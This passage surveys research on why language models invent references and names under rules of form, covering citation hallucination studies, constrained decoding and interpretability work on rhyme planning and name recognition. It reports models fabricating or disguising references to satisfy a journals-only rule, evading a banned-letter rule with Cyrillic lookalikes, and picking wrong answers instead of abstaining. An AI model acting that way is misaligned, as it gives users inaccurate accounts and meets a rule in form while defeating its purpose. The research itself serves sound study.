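When Naser varied the request, asking for "recent and influential" references gave a false rate of 74.1%, compared with 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" ones, and the rate was higher for recent work in all ten models. Both rates are too high because the scoring was strict. By Naser's classification, 58.3% of the references labelled hallucinated were probably real papers that narrowly missed the threshold. The consistent direction across models is therefore more informative than the percentages.

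Even a search tool does not remove the difficulty. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with web search the title and first author of a paper and asked for the full reference. The models filled in 92.7% of fields correctly for famous papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. There was no rule about dates to satisfy, so the drop came from the papers themselves. (Authors were among the most accurate fields in this test, but the prompt supplied the first author, and the main scoring checked only that author's surname.)

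Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the same questions with an older window, such as 2005 to 2010, which models know much better than the past five years. If verified references fell almost as far, the date restriction itself would be harmful. If they barely fell, the models' poor knowledge of recent work would explain most of the result. Zhao and colleagues did not test an older window, so their study shows that asking for recent references is risky, but not that all date restrictions are.

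### A journals-only rule

Restricting a request to journal articles can exclude papers that models recall very well, because the best-known papers in much of computer science appear at conferences. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, used this by asking GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics, such as diffusion models and federated learning. The prompt required every field, including volume, issue and page numbers, and did not offer a value such as "unknown" for fields the model couldn't fill.

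Each model answered with reasoning and with little or none. Students looked up the references on Google Scholar, and Niimi checked their results. Three kinds of failure could follow:

- a violation, meaning a real conference paper or preprint presented as what it is;
- a distortion, in this case a real paper made to look like a journal article;
- a fabrication, meaning a paper that does not exist.

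The table gives each as a share of 250 references. The last row is what remains after subtracting the other three, assuming they do not overlap.

| Outcome | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Distortion | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Fabrication | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
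| Real journal article | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

(Niimi also prints 8.8% for GPT-5.2's fabrications without reasoning, but the underlying count is 20 out of 250.)

Reasoning made both models much more likely to obey the rule. Distortions roughly doubled in both. Fabrications doubled in Gemini, while GPT-5.2's increase was small enough to be chance. Niimi describes this as exchanging honest violations for distortions that are harder to detect. That is true of some references, but the last row shows a larger improvement. Most of the violations that disappeared from GPT-5.2's answers were replaced by real journal articles, though some of those had minor errors.

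With reasoning, both models followed the rule more closely, but only GPT-5.2's references became more accurate overall. Niimi also counted references with correct details, whether or not they followed the rule. These rose from 140 to 166 out of 250 for GPT-5.2 but fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini.

One of the distorted references was to Autoformer, a method for forecasting time series:

| Field | Real paper | Reference from the model |
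|---|---|---|
| Authors | Wu, Xu, Wang and Long | Wu, Xu, Wang and Long |
| Year | 2021 | 2021 |
| Published in | *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* | *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* |
| Volume and issue | 34 | 35(10) |
| Pages | 22419–22430 | 1–15 |

The authors, year and title are correct, so the model had evidently learned about the paper. But the paper was published in *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems*, and the rule excluded conference proceedings. The model instead named a real journal in a related field and added the volume, issue and page numbers that a journal article would have.

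A search for the title would find the real paper and might reassure a hurried reader. The scoring in Zhao and colleagues' study would also pass the reference, because the title, authors and year alone score 0.95. Catching the error requires comparing the journal and page numbers with the publisher's record.

Of the 57 complete fabrications that the two models produced with reasoning, 25 were surveys or reviews and 19 named IEEE journals. One was a review of "privacy-preserving knowledge distillation" in *IEEE Access*, a journal that covers many subjects. A survey could plausibly exist on almost any topic and appear in a broad journal, so such a title easily fits its place in a reference, just as Polreese fits the rhyme.

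Niimi's study didn't include a test without the journals-only rule, so it can't show how much distortion the rule caused. The form also required an issue number, which many conference papers don't have, so the model might have altered some details even if the instructions had allowed conference papers. However, most of the distortions turned conference papers into journal articles, which points to the rule as a cause.

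### Rules that exclude what the model knows

The choice of citation style excluded no papers and made no measurable difference. The year window excluded most of the papers the models knew, and verified references fell by at least two-thirds in all four models. The journals-only rule similarly narrowed the choice of papers, but the evidence that it caused the errors is less direct. Whether a rule excludes true answers a model could otherwise give seems to matter more than whether it concerns form or content.

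Rhyme is a surface constraint, like APA style, but it can rule out a true answer, as it ruled out "Leicester" at the end of Denise's limerick. Rhyme should therefore act more like a limit on publication years than like a citation style, although none of these studies tested verse.

The altered Autoformer reference is probably the closest parallel to the Polreese case. Many of the models' errors under the year-window rule occurred because they lacked information on enough recent papers. But the model that altered the Autoformer reference had the paper's correct details and could not use all of them without breaking the rule. The model that wrote about Polreese had the same problem with Leicester.

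## Why a rule of form moves probability towards invented names

A rule of form can make an invented name likely without reducing the model's knowledge. The rule excludes some texts, and the remaining texts become more likely because probabilities must add up to one. If the rule excludes the true name but allows an invented one, the model will write the invented name, even if it would almost never do so in free prose.

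### The conditional distribution

Let P(x) be the probability that a model writes the text x when no rule applies. The probability of x given the rule is the probability that the model writes x and x obeys the rule, divided by the probability that the model writes anything that obeys it. A particular text either obeys the rule or breaks it, so this simplifies to

P(x | rule) = P(x) / Z if x obeys the rule, and 0 if it does not

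where Z is the total probability of all the texts that obey the rule. Every surviving text gains by the same factor, 1/Z, so a text that was three times as likely as another still is. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, treat this conditional distribution as the ideal target for any system that must never break a rule. Of all the distributions that always obey the rule, it is the closest to the original model.

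In this constructed example, a model has only a patchy memory of where Denise grew up, and it must end a line of verse with her hometown and rhyme it with "peace". Without the rhyme, the model would give the true name, Leicester, with probability 0.50, admit that it doesn't know with probability 0.30, and invent a town with probability 0.20. Leicester doesn't rhyme with "peace", and neither do most of the invented towns. The invented towns that do rhyme have a total probability of 0.02.

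A strict rhyme rule removes Leicester, the admission and the non-rhyming inventions. Only the rhyming inventions remain, so Z is 0.02 and their probability is 0.02 / 0.02, or 100%.

A rule in a prompt is softer, because the model can break it. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) covers both cases with one formula, which multiplies the probability of each text by a score of zero or more and then rescales. Suppose rhyming answers score 1 and all others score 0.02. Leicester falls to 0.010 and the admission to 0.006. The inventions come to 0.02 + 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.0236. Dividing each by the total, 0.0396, gives the third column of the table. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a Denise who grew up in Nice, so the true name rhymes.

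| Answer | No rule | Strict rule | Soft rule | Strict rule, true name rhymes | Soft rule, true name rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True name | 50% | 0% | 25% | 96% | 94% |
| Admission | 30% | 0% | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| Invented name | 20% | 100% | 60% | 4% | 4% |

When the true name rhymes, the effect largely vanishes. Invented names even become rarer than in prose, because the rule excludes most of them but allows the true name. The rule still makes the model less likely to admit that it doesn't know, which would matter more if it did not know the answer.

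The result under the strict rule doesn't depend on the model being unsure. Suppose the request supplies Leicester, and the model would name a rhyming town only once in 10,000 prose replies. Under the strict rule, it would still name the rhyming town every time. Under the soft rule, it would give the invented name only about 0.5% of the time. A well-informed model would write Polreese often only if the rhyme were weighted very heavily relative to everything else.

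The 0.02 is made up, and nobody has measured the equivalent figure for a real request for verse. When a model reads "make it rhyme", the instruction becomes part of its context and changes its probabilities in whatever way it learned in training, without the model doing this calculation. Kim and colleagues used prompting as one way to approximate the target, but found that it tends to lose some of the target's variety.

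### What masking does instead

Constrained decoding, or masking, rescales the probabilities of the legal tokens at each step, not those of whole texts, so it doesn't produce the model's distribution conditional on the whole text being legal. The software checks whether the text so far could still be completed legally, but doesn't account for how likely the model is to complete it that way.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with strings of five binary digits. The model gives all 32 strings the same probability. The rule allows 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1, so under the conditional distribution each of the 17 legal strings has a probability of 1/17, or about 6%. With masking, the first digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, since both are legal beginnings. After a 0, every other digit must be 0, so 00000 appears half the time.

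Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, give a formula for the distortion. At each step, some share of the model's probability falls on legal tokens. Let M(x) be the product of those shares over all the steps of the text x. Then for any two legal texts,

masked(x) / masked(y) = P(x) / P(y) × M(y) / M(x)

The conditional distribution would keep only the first ratio. For 00000, all the probability is legal at the first step and half is legal at each of the other four, so M is 1/16. For 10000, M is 1. Masking therefore makes 00000 sixteen times as likely as 10000, although the model gave them equal probability. In general, masking favours texts that pass through points where most of the model's probability was on something illegal, such as a slot that calls for a true name the rule forbids.

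Their main example involves the name of a function in PyTorch, a software library. A programmer needs the rank of a matrix. The model's first choice, `matrix_rank`, has a probability of 57.44%, but version 2.0 of the library no longer has a function under that name. The second choice, `linalg.matrix_rank`, has 19.21% and is correct. A third function, `matrix_power`, does something else entirely and has 0.20%. The masked model proceeds as follows:

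1. It writes "matrix", with a probability of about 60%. This is legal, because other functions begin that way.
2. After the underscore, 99.59% of its probability is on "rank", which the software blocks.
3. It has to continue from "matrix_", and the most likely legal continuation is "power".

The wrong function, `matrix_power`, ends up with a probability of 57.70%. If the software had instead removed `matrix_rank` from the list of complete names and rescaled the rest, `matrix_power` would have had about 0.5% and the correct function about 45%. Like Nice in the limerick, `matrix_power` is a real name but the wrong one.

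### Methods that correct the distortion

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, which means letting the model write freely, discarding any text that breaks the rule, and trying again. Kim and colleagues show that this reproduces the conditional distribution exactly. The drawback is that it takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is 50 in the strict version of Denise's example. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for test files in a strict format, and only 2 of 500 attempts were valid.

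AdapTrack needs less computation because it backtracks. When "rank" turns out to be illegal, the software recalculates how likely the earlier tokens should have been. The probability of starting with "matrix" drops from about 60% to 0.55%, so the software keeps that start only about 1% of the time and otherwise tries another. Li and colleagues tested this on 419 functions that had moved to longer names in a newer version of another library, TensorFlow. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B wrote the correct current name on its first attempt 18% of the time with masking and 55% of the time with backtracking. Backtracking required roughly 60% more calls to the model, on average across the four models tested. On code from real projects, the improvement was smaller, from 36% to 49%.

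Markov chain methods start from a legal text and revise it repeatedly. In Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' version, the software cuts the text at a random point and has the model write a new ending under masking. It then accepts the new text y in place of the old text x with probability

min(1, [P(y) × q(x | y)] / [P(x) × q(y | x)])

where q(y | x) is the chance of proposing y when the current text is x. The q terms compensate for the bias in how masking proposes texts. Z cancels out, so the software never has to calculate it. Every version is legal, and the longer the chain runs, the closer its output comes to the conditional distribution.

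Loula and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, in which the model writes several drafts at once. At each step, the software multiplies each draft's weight by the share of the model's probability that fell on legal continuations. These shares make up M in the AdapTrack formula, so the weights undo the distortion. From time to time the software drops drafts with low weights and copies those with high ones. A draft that began with "matrix_" would lose nearly all its weight at the next step.

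Özgü and colleagues show that the ideal correction at each step multiplies a token's probability by the chance that the rest of the text will obey the rule. In the binary example, that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which restores the correct split of 1/17 to 16/17. Calculating the chance exactly is impractical for most rules, so they trained a small classifier to estimate it. On a set of 14 grammars, the corrected output was on average four to five times closer to the target than masked output, at nearly the same speed.

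Training the model to follow the rule would not remove the need for such methods. Kim and colleagues note that fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, so a trained model can still break the rule. They also prove that no efficient model that writes token by token can match the conditional distribution for every rule, assuming that P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly. Their proof uses a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a rule that accepts only correct solutions. To write puzzles with the right probabilities, the model would have to determine whether each puzzle has a solution before writing one.

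### When the rule excludes the honest answer

These corrections help when an accurate text satisfies the rule but masking rarely produces it. Denise's limerick could be such a case, because "Leicester" can go in the middle of a line. Suppose, in another constructed example, that a model begins the last line with "In the city of" nine times out of ten and with "In Leicester" once. After the first opening, only 2% of its probability is on towns that rhyme, all of them invented. After the second, half of its probability is on endings that rhyme. A working rhyme filter would keep the nine-to-one split, so 90% of the limericks would contain an invented town. The conditional distribution weights each opening by how often it leads to a rhyme: 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for the first and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the second. About 26% of the limericks would then contain an invented town.

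The corrections can't help if the rule allows no honest text. In the first example, the hometown had to be the last word, and neither Leicester nor the admission rhymed. Both have zero probability under the conditional distribution, so rejection sampling, Markov chains and sequential Monte Carlo would all produce an invented town every time. The same applies to a required form field that accepts only towns from a fixed list when the document doesn't name one. The rule itself has to change, by allowing "not stated" or letting the name move to another part of the line.

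### Lipograms

A lipogram is a text that avoids a particular letter. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, five tasks, such as summarising the history of artificial intelligence, and had it avoid each of the five vowels in turn. They compared four sampling methods, generating 25 texts with each. Four AI researchers rated the texts for quality and for whether they kept to the spirit of the rule by choosing suitable words instead of dropping letters or replacing them with lookalikes.

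| Method | Quality (1–5) | Spirit of the rule (1–3) | Model calls per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1 |
| Partial backtracking | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

With the instruction alone, the model wrote well but still used the banned letter, which automatically gave a text the lowest score for spirit. Masking enforced the rule, but the model often obeyed it in ways that defeated its purpose. With "a" banned, it credited early work on artificial intelligence to "Clrk Quincy Shrffngton". With "u" banned, it wrote Alan Turing's surname in Cyrillic, which was allowed because the ban covered only the Latin letter.

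Melcer and colleagues' method backtracks part of the way when it reaches an error, which brings it closer to the conditional distribution. With the letter "u" banned, it produced an accurate sentence about Allen Newell and Herbert A. Simon, two real pioneers whose names contain no "u". With "a" banned, it attributed the Mona Lisa to "Leonymus Léonifor de Vinci", because the rule excluded "Leonardo da Vinci", as rhyme excluded "Leicester". A writer could have followed the rule honestly by leaving the artist unnamed and calling the sitter "this smiling Florentine". But a model that has learned to begin such a paragraph with the painter's name gives such wording a low probability, so even a good approximation to the conditional distribution may seldom include it.

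The ASAp method learns from each failed attempt and approaches the conditional distribution in the long run. In this test it reached its limit of 2,000 calls, often after a few words, so its low scores reflect the number of calls it needs rather than the quality of the conditional distribution.

These names are only anecdotal evidence, because nobody counted the inventions or checked the texts for accuracy. They also don't all favour backtracking. When the letter was "e", the masked model used the painting's real Italian name, "La Gioconda", while the backtracking method produced "La Joconda or La Hora".

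### Models that refuse the form

The conditional distribution's predictions can be compared with Usman's results on forms. GPT-5.5 invented public reactions in 2% of its prose answers. If a form excludes every honest answer, rescaling should raise that rate to 100%, which is what he found. If the form includes an escape value, the rate should stay near 2%, and he found 0%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 does not fit this explanation. It invented reactions in 55% of its prose answers but refused to fill in any form that lacked escape values. Under a soft rule, a model may still refuse sometimes, but a rule that penalises refusals and leaves completed forms alone can only raise the share of inventions, so it can't explain a fall from 55% to zero. The form must have changed Haiku's behaviour in some other way, perhaps by making it more obvious that the information was missing.

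Escape values, such as a permitted "insufficient evidence", give a second test of whether a form only removes illegal answers. If it does, a model should use the escape value about as often as it admits ignorance in prose. For the four commercial models, the rates of invention in prose and in forms with escape values were within nine percentage points. Some open models used the escape value far less often than their prose would suggest, and Gemma 4 26B used it more often. Rescaling can't produce a shift in either direction, so something the models learned in training must contribute.

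### Whether training favours compliance over abstention

Usman suggests that developers train models to treat a schema as a hard requirement and admitting ignorance as a preference, so the models follow the schema when the two conflict. He takes the differences between the Claude models as a sign that a developer can train a model to handle the conflict. He did not test this explanation, and the Claude models differ in many ways besides their training on forms.

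Comparing a model before and after a stage of training is more informative. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple sums with two answer options, both wrong, and told them to reply only with A or B. A model passed if it objected or gave the correct answer anyway.

| Model | After pretraining | After instruction training | After training on preferences |
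|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99% | Not reported | 16% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92% | 12% | 100% |

The drop in Qwen2-Math's score supports Usman's explanation, and so does DeepSeekMath's drop after instruction training. But DeepSeekMath recovered completely in the next stage, so training a model to be helpful doesn't have to make it comply with a faulty question. A pretrained model may also pass this test partly because it doesn't treat "only A or B" as an order. A warning that the right answer might be missing raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from almost zero to 99%, which suggests the model could recognise the problem but complied with the question by default.

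These models are all from 2024, and newer ones do better, though not perfectly. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) removed the correct answer from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. It told models to abstain if no option was right, and said that they would lose a point for a wrong choice but face no penalty for abstaining. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 11.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 20.7% of the time. The rates were almost as high, 10.2% and 19.4%, on questions that each model had answered correctly in every run when the right option was present, so ignorance explains little of the result.

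In further tests on six other models, changing the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference. The wording of the instruction mattered more. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, stating that there might be no valid option cut wrong choices on questions without one to 9%, compared with 31% when the prompt mentioned only the penalty. We would expect this pattern if models respond more to what the instructions permit than to the penalty for an error. The tests don't show how models came to do so, because Kim and Jung did not vary the training.

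Training can also push models towards not answering. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added the option "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions that all had definite answers. Three commercial models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word had nearly the same effect. One model's output described using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. In the open models examined, this tendency came mainly from instruction training and was weaker in larger models.

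Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could have answered these questions, but that is true of only some of them. Without the extra option, the models got about 66% of the skipped questions right, when guessing would have given 50%. If they either knew an answer or guessed, they knew only about a third. The extra option also had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general preference for answering over abstaining. It fits better with models learning to abstain on particular kinds of question, which often don't include sentiment fields in forms.

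*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides direct evidence that rewards affect abstention. Raising the reward for "I don't know" during training reduced wrong answers, and a moderate reward did so without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument that tests and training encourage guessing, but the experiment concerned uncertainty about answers, not rules of form.

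The two explanations are compatible because they apply at different points. Training determines how likely a model is to admit ignorance and how heavily it weighs a rule in a prompt (0.30 and 0.02 in Denise's example). The conditional distribution describes how those probabilities change when a rule excludes some of the answers. This change is unavoidable when the rule is enforced, however well developers have trained the model, but a model can learn to break a rule that is only in the prompt, as Haiku did.

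To test Usman's explanation directly, researchers could train several copies of one model with different rewards for completing a form but the same reward for admitting ignorance. If the copies behaved alike in prose, but those rewarded more for completing forms invented more in forms with an escape value, that reward would be the cause.

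## How models plan a rhyme and recognise a name

The conditional distribution describes which texts become more likely under a rule, but it doesn't explain when a model selects a name or why nothing stops it from writing one that doesn't exist. Researchers have traced two mechanisms inside models that are relevant to Polreese. One prepares a rhyme before the end of the line, and the other distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Researchers have studied the two only separately, so any link between them is still a hypothesis.

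### Features, attribution graphs and steering

For each token, a model computes long lists of numbers, called its internal activity. A single number rarely corresponds to one concept, so researchers train a second network to rewrite the activity as a combination of features, which are patterns they can link to a concept such as "rabbit" or "unfamiliar name". They label a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active, so the labels are interpretations.

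An attribution graph shows which features strengthened or weakened others as a model produced a particular word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin".

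The graphs describe a simplified copy of the model, so they only suggest how the real one works. Researchers test the suggestion by steering, the kind of change to a model's activity that Shen and colleagues used to set its style:

new activity = old activity + α × d

Here d is the direction in the activity that corresponds to a feature, and α sets how strongly to push along it. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used the "Texas" step. They found their graphs' explanations satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

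### The "rabbit" couplet

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's researchers had guessed that the model wrote such lines word by word without much forethought. The attribution graph suggested a different sequence:

1. The end of "grab it" activates features for words with a similar sound.
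2. At the line break, before Haiku has written any of the second line, those features activate others for possible end words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which make "like" more probable in the middle of the line.
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features make "rabbit" itself more probable.

Steering experiments supported this account. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also tried suppressing both words and injecting a feature for "green" at each token in turn. This changed the ending only when done at the line break.

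They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The word did not have to rhyme. After a first line about a bot named Claude, Haiku had originally written that the bot's responses "were never flawed", but with "green" injected, it wrote that the bot "tried to be helpful and green". In another published success, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "timid hare", so the feature seems to carry the meaning of "rabbit" as well as the word. A name that nobody has used before, such as "Polreese", has no established meaning and probably no feature of its own, so we can't assume that a model would plan it in the same way.

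The 70% measures how often a plan works once researchers have put it there, not how often Haiku plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or their set of 30 million features lacks features for some of the words it plans.

Anthropic later found the same plan in a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe its activity in words and another to convert the description back into activity. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the edited description back into activity, and steered Opus with the difference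 between the edited and original versions. The edit worked about half the time, and one line ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit was needed because the descriptions are not reliable by themselves. For example, they can name a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty. This test used the same carrot couplet, so it extends the finding to a second model but not to other kinds of verse.

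### Rhyme planning in open models

Outside researchers can't examine the internal activity of Anthropic's models, so in 2026 several groups looked for rhyme planning in open models. Two of the groups divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model's internal activity represents the rhyme in advance, and this representation helps cause the rhyme. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the earlier words so that the rhyme fits.

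Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with between one and 32 billion parameters. They did not look for features. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", for example, they calculated

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activity for "pain" lines − average activity for "sick" lines)

and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. When they added it at the line's last word, the rhyme changed in every model, and most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the original one. When they added it at the line break, the effect was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, two of Google's open models.

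To test backward planning, researchers took a finished second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word and hid the first line, so the model had to supply the word without knowing what it should rhyme with. All the models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, so the line itself must have led towards it. When steering changed the rhyme, the wording before it changed too. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B ended a line with "where true joy will sing", but it wrote "bathed in golden light" when steered towards words like "night".

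Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reached a less favourable conclusion about Alibaba's Qwen-3 family of open models. Like Lindsey and colleagues, they used features and attribution graphs. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, produced a correct rhyme for about 60% of the first lines. When the researchers replaced the features for one rhyme sound with those for another, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

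They found little backward planning. The steered model reached the new rhyme about equally often from the end of the steered line and the end of the original one. If it had shaped the line to suit the new rhyme, the steered line should have led to that rhyme more often. The graphs suggested a simpler process, in which the model starts the second line with little preparation. Near the end, features for "near end of line" become active, and the model retrieves the sound from the first line.

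Qwen-3 could plan over shorter distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" because features for "accountant" were already active. In a minority of couplets, features also prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined the difference between information a model contains and information it uses. They generated 1,200 couplets, had models complete the second lines, and trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the models' activity at different points. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, a probe could predict the word much better from activity at the line break than from activity at the words that followed.

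They then tested whether the models used that information by copying activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Copying it at the line break changed the rhyme in 67% of completions for Gemma 3 27B and in no more than 7% for any of the other 13 models. Copying it at the last word of the first line worked in 75% of completions for Llama 3.1 70B and 76% for Qwen3 32B. In those two models, the line break contained the rhyme but apparently did nothing with it. (The copying tests used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each, so the percentages are rough.)

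Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the line-break result in four smaller models (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters). As each model wrote the last line of a four-line poem, he injected a word at the preceding line break. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" opened 703 of 720 lines, but the rhyme at the end did not change. For example, one poem's third line ended in "about". Without the injection, the model's most likely last line was "Her heart was filled with doubt". With "around" injected, it was "Around the town, she went about", which still rhymes with "about".

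Jacopin also ran a test that did not depend on finding the right features. He wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of line three, then copied all the model's activity at that line break from one poem to the other. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without copying, a difference that could be chance. The test could have detected a rate of about 1.4%, so it would have revealed any important plan at the line break. It covered only Gemma 2 2B, because the small Llama model rarely rhymed on the poems the test required.

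### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | Edit at the line break | Where else an edit changed the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Changed the ending | Nowhere else, in the one poem they tested at every token |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Clear effect in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B only | Last word of the first line, in every model |
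| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Clear effect in Gemma 3 27B only | Last word of the first line, in most models above about 3 billion parameters |
| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | No reliable change of rhyme | Just before the final word |

Much of the disagreement is about where a model stores the rhyme. If it stores the sound at the last word of the first line and retrieves it when needed, an edit at the line break has no effect, even though the model has the rhyme in advance. Gemma 3 27B copies the sound to the line break about halfway through its layers, and Ma and Rui traced most of this copying to five attention heads. Haiku appears to use the line break too.

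Size explains part of the difference. Jacopin's models were all smaller than any model shown to use the line break to plan a rhyme, and he calls his result a boundary condition, not a refutation. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 70B does not use the line break this way, while the much smaller Gemma 3 27B does. Some difference in the two families' design or training must also matter, but Ma and Rui could not identify it.

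The tools also differ. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished word and traced back to the features that had caused it. Jacopin had no graphs for this kind of tracing in his models, so he searched for features that make a given word more likely as the next output. Such features work well for inserting a word immediately but may be poor at representing a plan for later, which would explain why "around" kept appearing at the start of the line. His copying test avoids this problem but covers only one model.

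Maar and colleagues tested Qwen-3, as did Hanna and Ameisen, and they probably disagree about backward planning because they measured it differently. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so even a slight hint in the wording could raise the score. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line visible and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, which may have hidden any small contribution from the wording. The two results are compatible if these models prepare only the last few words of a line, which would fit both "Bathed in golden light" and "in the night".

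The dependable finding for Denise's limerick is that most of these models have the rhyme sound available well before they write the rhyming word. The evidence that a model picks a particular end word early comes mainly from Anthropic's models. None of the studies tested limericks, in which the last line rhymes with lines one and two and not with the line just before it. A current model that drafts its verse in visible working can also plan there, and anyone with access to the working can read the rhymes it rejected.

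### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Haiku avoids answering questions about people it doesn't know. It completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when a user asked the same question in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

The attribution graph for the chat contained "can't answer" features. These seem to be on by default, because features that respond to almost any user message activate them. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress both the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

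Steering experiments mostly confirmed this. When the researchers strengthened the known-name features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with a word such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. Most of the edits also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers believe they have found only part of the mechanism.

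The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that other people wrote. The known-name features were weakly active and held back the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-name features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It also declined, without this intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project.

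The idea of a name check came from earlier work on open models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, collected basketball players, films, cities and songs and asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about them, such as where a player was born. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature they calculated

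separation = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

They reversed the subtraction to look for features that respond to known names. In each direction, they chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four categories, so that it would work for every kind of name. The feature for unknown names responded to the player "Wilson Brown", the film title "20 Angry Men" and the city "Anthon" in a sentence about where someone was born.

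The researchers then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often, while strengthening the known-name feature had only a small effect. The pattern was similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-name feature also reduced later parts of the model's attention to the name, which the model normally uses to retrieve facts about it.

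Ferrando and colleagues had found these features in the version of the model without chat training, so the model could already tell known names from unknown ones. Chat training seems to have connected that distinction to declining to answer. This fits Haiku's guess of pickleball when it was completing a text instead of replying to a user.

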